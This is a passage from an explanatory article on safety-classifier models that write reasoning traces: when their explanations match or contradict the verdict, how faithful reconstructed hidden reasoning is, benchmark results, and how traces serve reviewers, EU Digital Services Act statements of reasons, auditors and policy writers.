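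An operator who shows the explanation to anyone should present it as a justification written after the verdict.

Depending on the threshold, the explanation can also contradict the operator's decision. In one of the paper's examples, a shop prohibits "wildlife and hunting tools", and a user asks for marketing points for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. The guard assigns the request to the shop's prohibited-goods category with a confidence of 0.67, then generates an explanation of why it belongs there. The paper's threshold for prompts is 0.5, so the decision is "unsafe" and the explanation matches it. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.7, the decision would be "safe", but the guard would still generate the same explanation of a violation. An operator who raises thresholds therefore needs to check the final decision before showing anyone the explanation.

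The mousetrap explanation has a grounding problem too. It mentions local licensing and environmental compliance, neither of which is in the shop's rule.

### Hidden reasoning and reconstructed text

On an H100, Islam and colleagues measured these times for LR-Guard, which reasons in hidden tokens, and for ARBITER, its teacher:

| Output | One prompt at a time | GPU time per prompt, batches of 50 |
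|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, full output | 9.82 s | 0.664 s |
| LR-Guard, label and cited phrases | 0.51 s | 0.061 s |
| LR-Guard, with reconstructed text | 2.80 s | 0.145 s |

LR-Guard's 19-fold speed-up on single prompts shrank to 10.9-fold in batches. With the text included, it was still 3.5 and 4.6 times faster than ARBITER. Most of its half-second runtime goes to writing the label and phrases in a structured format. When it returned only the one-word winner, it took 0.07 seconds, so the hidden reasoning takes very little time.

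Training rewards reconstructed text for matching what ARBITER wrote about the same prompt, not for describing how LR-Guard decided. One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with ARBITER's originals and found that 72 preserved the meaning of all three parts. The reconstructed deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's own label in 85 cases and contradicted or failed to support it in the other 15.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the hidden tokens affect the verdict by replacing the tokens' internal states with those from another prompt of similar length. States from a prompt with the same label raised the guard's average confidence in the correct label, while states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. This is good evidence that the verdict depends partly on the hidden tokens, but it does not show that the reconstructed argument describes them correctly. A further test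 could replace the states and check whether the argument changes along with the verdict.

### What OpenAI says about gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI recommends having gpt-oss-safeguard reason from a written policy when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train one, or when good labels with explanations matter more than speed.

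OpenAI's technical report tests the models on several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if every verdict is right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The scores look low because the test is strict. If each item came with ten policies and mistakes were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy.

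OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. The verdict-first guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* also scored higher than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On the shop's newly added rules, the guard had an F1 of 91 against 77, mainly because it caught 84% of violations and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 64%. On standard prompts the averages were 82.8 and 77.2, but the gap shrinks from 5.6 points to about 2.2 without one set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Alibaba's team built the shop test and trained its guard on policies in the same format, so an independent test might show a smaller difference.

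According to the technical report, OpenAI did not directly grade the wording of the traces during training, partly to keep them useful for understanding the models. As a result, training did not directly correct the misstatements of policy that OpenAI warns about. A developer can read the traces for clues about an error, but should not forward them to users as official reasons.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced ready-made policies on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a separate tool for detecting child sexual abuse material.

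### Reviewers

The child-safety tool assigns each image a score to guide human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, an organisation that makes open safety tools, adds that a company gets access only if it has a way to review flagged content and report it to the US centre for missing and exploited children.

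Unlike a score, a reasoning trace can direct reviewers to the relevant rule or to a sentence deep in a long post, but a fluent argument for the wrong verdict may also persuade them. Whether traces help overall depends on how often the guard is wrong if, for example, they make reviewers better at upholding correct verdicts (95% instead of 90%) but worse at overturning wrong ones (70% instead of 80%).

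| Queue of 1,000 posts | Guard's wrong verdicts | Reviewers' errors without traces | Reviewers' errors with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident cases | 55 | 106 | 64 |
| Uncertain cases | 289 | 129 | 122 |

The guard's error counts match ResponseGuard's rates, but the reviewers' percentages are invented. Under these assumptions, traces help a lot on the confident cases and hardly at all on the uncertain ones, which an operator is most likely to send to a person.

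An operator can measure the real percentages by randomly showing or hiding traces on posts with carefully checked labels, including many that the guard got wrong. Review time alone would be misleading, because reviewers who accept every verdict are the fastest. Until then, a sensible precaution is to ask reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the trace.

### People who appeal

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets out what a hosting service must tell users when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement of reasons has to cover:

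- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances the service relied on
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the legal ground or the term in question, with an explanation of why the content violates it
- how the user can challenge the decision

A trace can help with the facts and the explanation, but it contains nothing about duration or appeals. For the seedlings post, a suitable statement might be:

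```
We removed your post permanently because it offers goods for sale
("two euros a pot"), which the forum rules forbid. Our software
flagged the post and a moderator confirmed the decision. You can
reply to ask for a review, use an out-of-court dispute body or
go to court.
```

A program can check that the quoted words appear in the post and that the rule exists, which would catch some invented reasons. The requirement to give the facts "relied on" is harder to meet when no person was involved. If the guard flagged the seedlings because of "Message me", a statement that cites the price gives a valid ground for removal but not the one that produced the verdict. The article doesn't mention model reasoning, so a service cannot assume that a trace meets this requirement. When a moderator has read the post and applied the rule, the service can give the moderator's reasons and needs the guard's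 much less.

The Act also requires online platforms, other than micro and small enterprises, to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and not to rely on automation alone. These platforms therefore could not reject an appeal based only on a second trace from the same guard.

### Auditors and policy writers

Auditors usually review a decision weeks after it was made. If the guard model generates explanations only on request, the operator has to keep the content, the exact policy and the model version, because a newer model would explain its own verdict instead of the original one. The record should also state whether the explanation was generated before the verdict, after it or as part of a reconstruction. Na suggests attaching explanations only for audits and starting with the cases that have the least certain scores. Audits also need a random sample because the model makes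 some mistakes with high confidence.

Policy writers may get the most from imperfect traces, because they can test what they learn. OpenAI reports that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. Suppose some traces on the gardening forum count swapping seedlings for jam jars as a sale and others don't. The moderators can decide whether it is one, add a sentence about swaps to the rule, and run the guard again on a few hundred labelled posts. If the verdicts on swaps improve and the others stay the same, the new sentence works, whether or not the traces gave the guard's real reasons.
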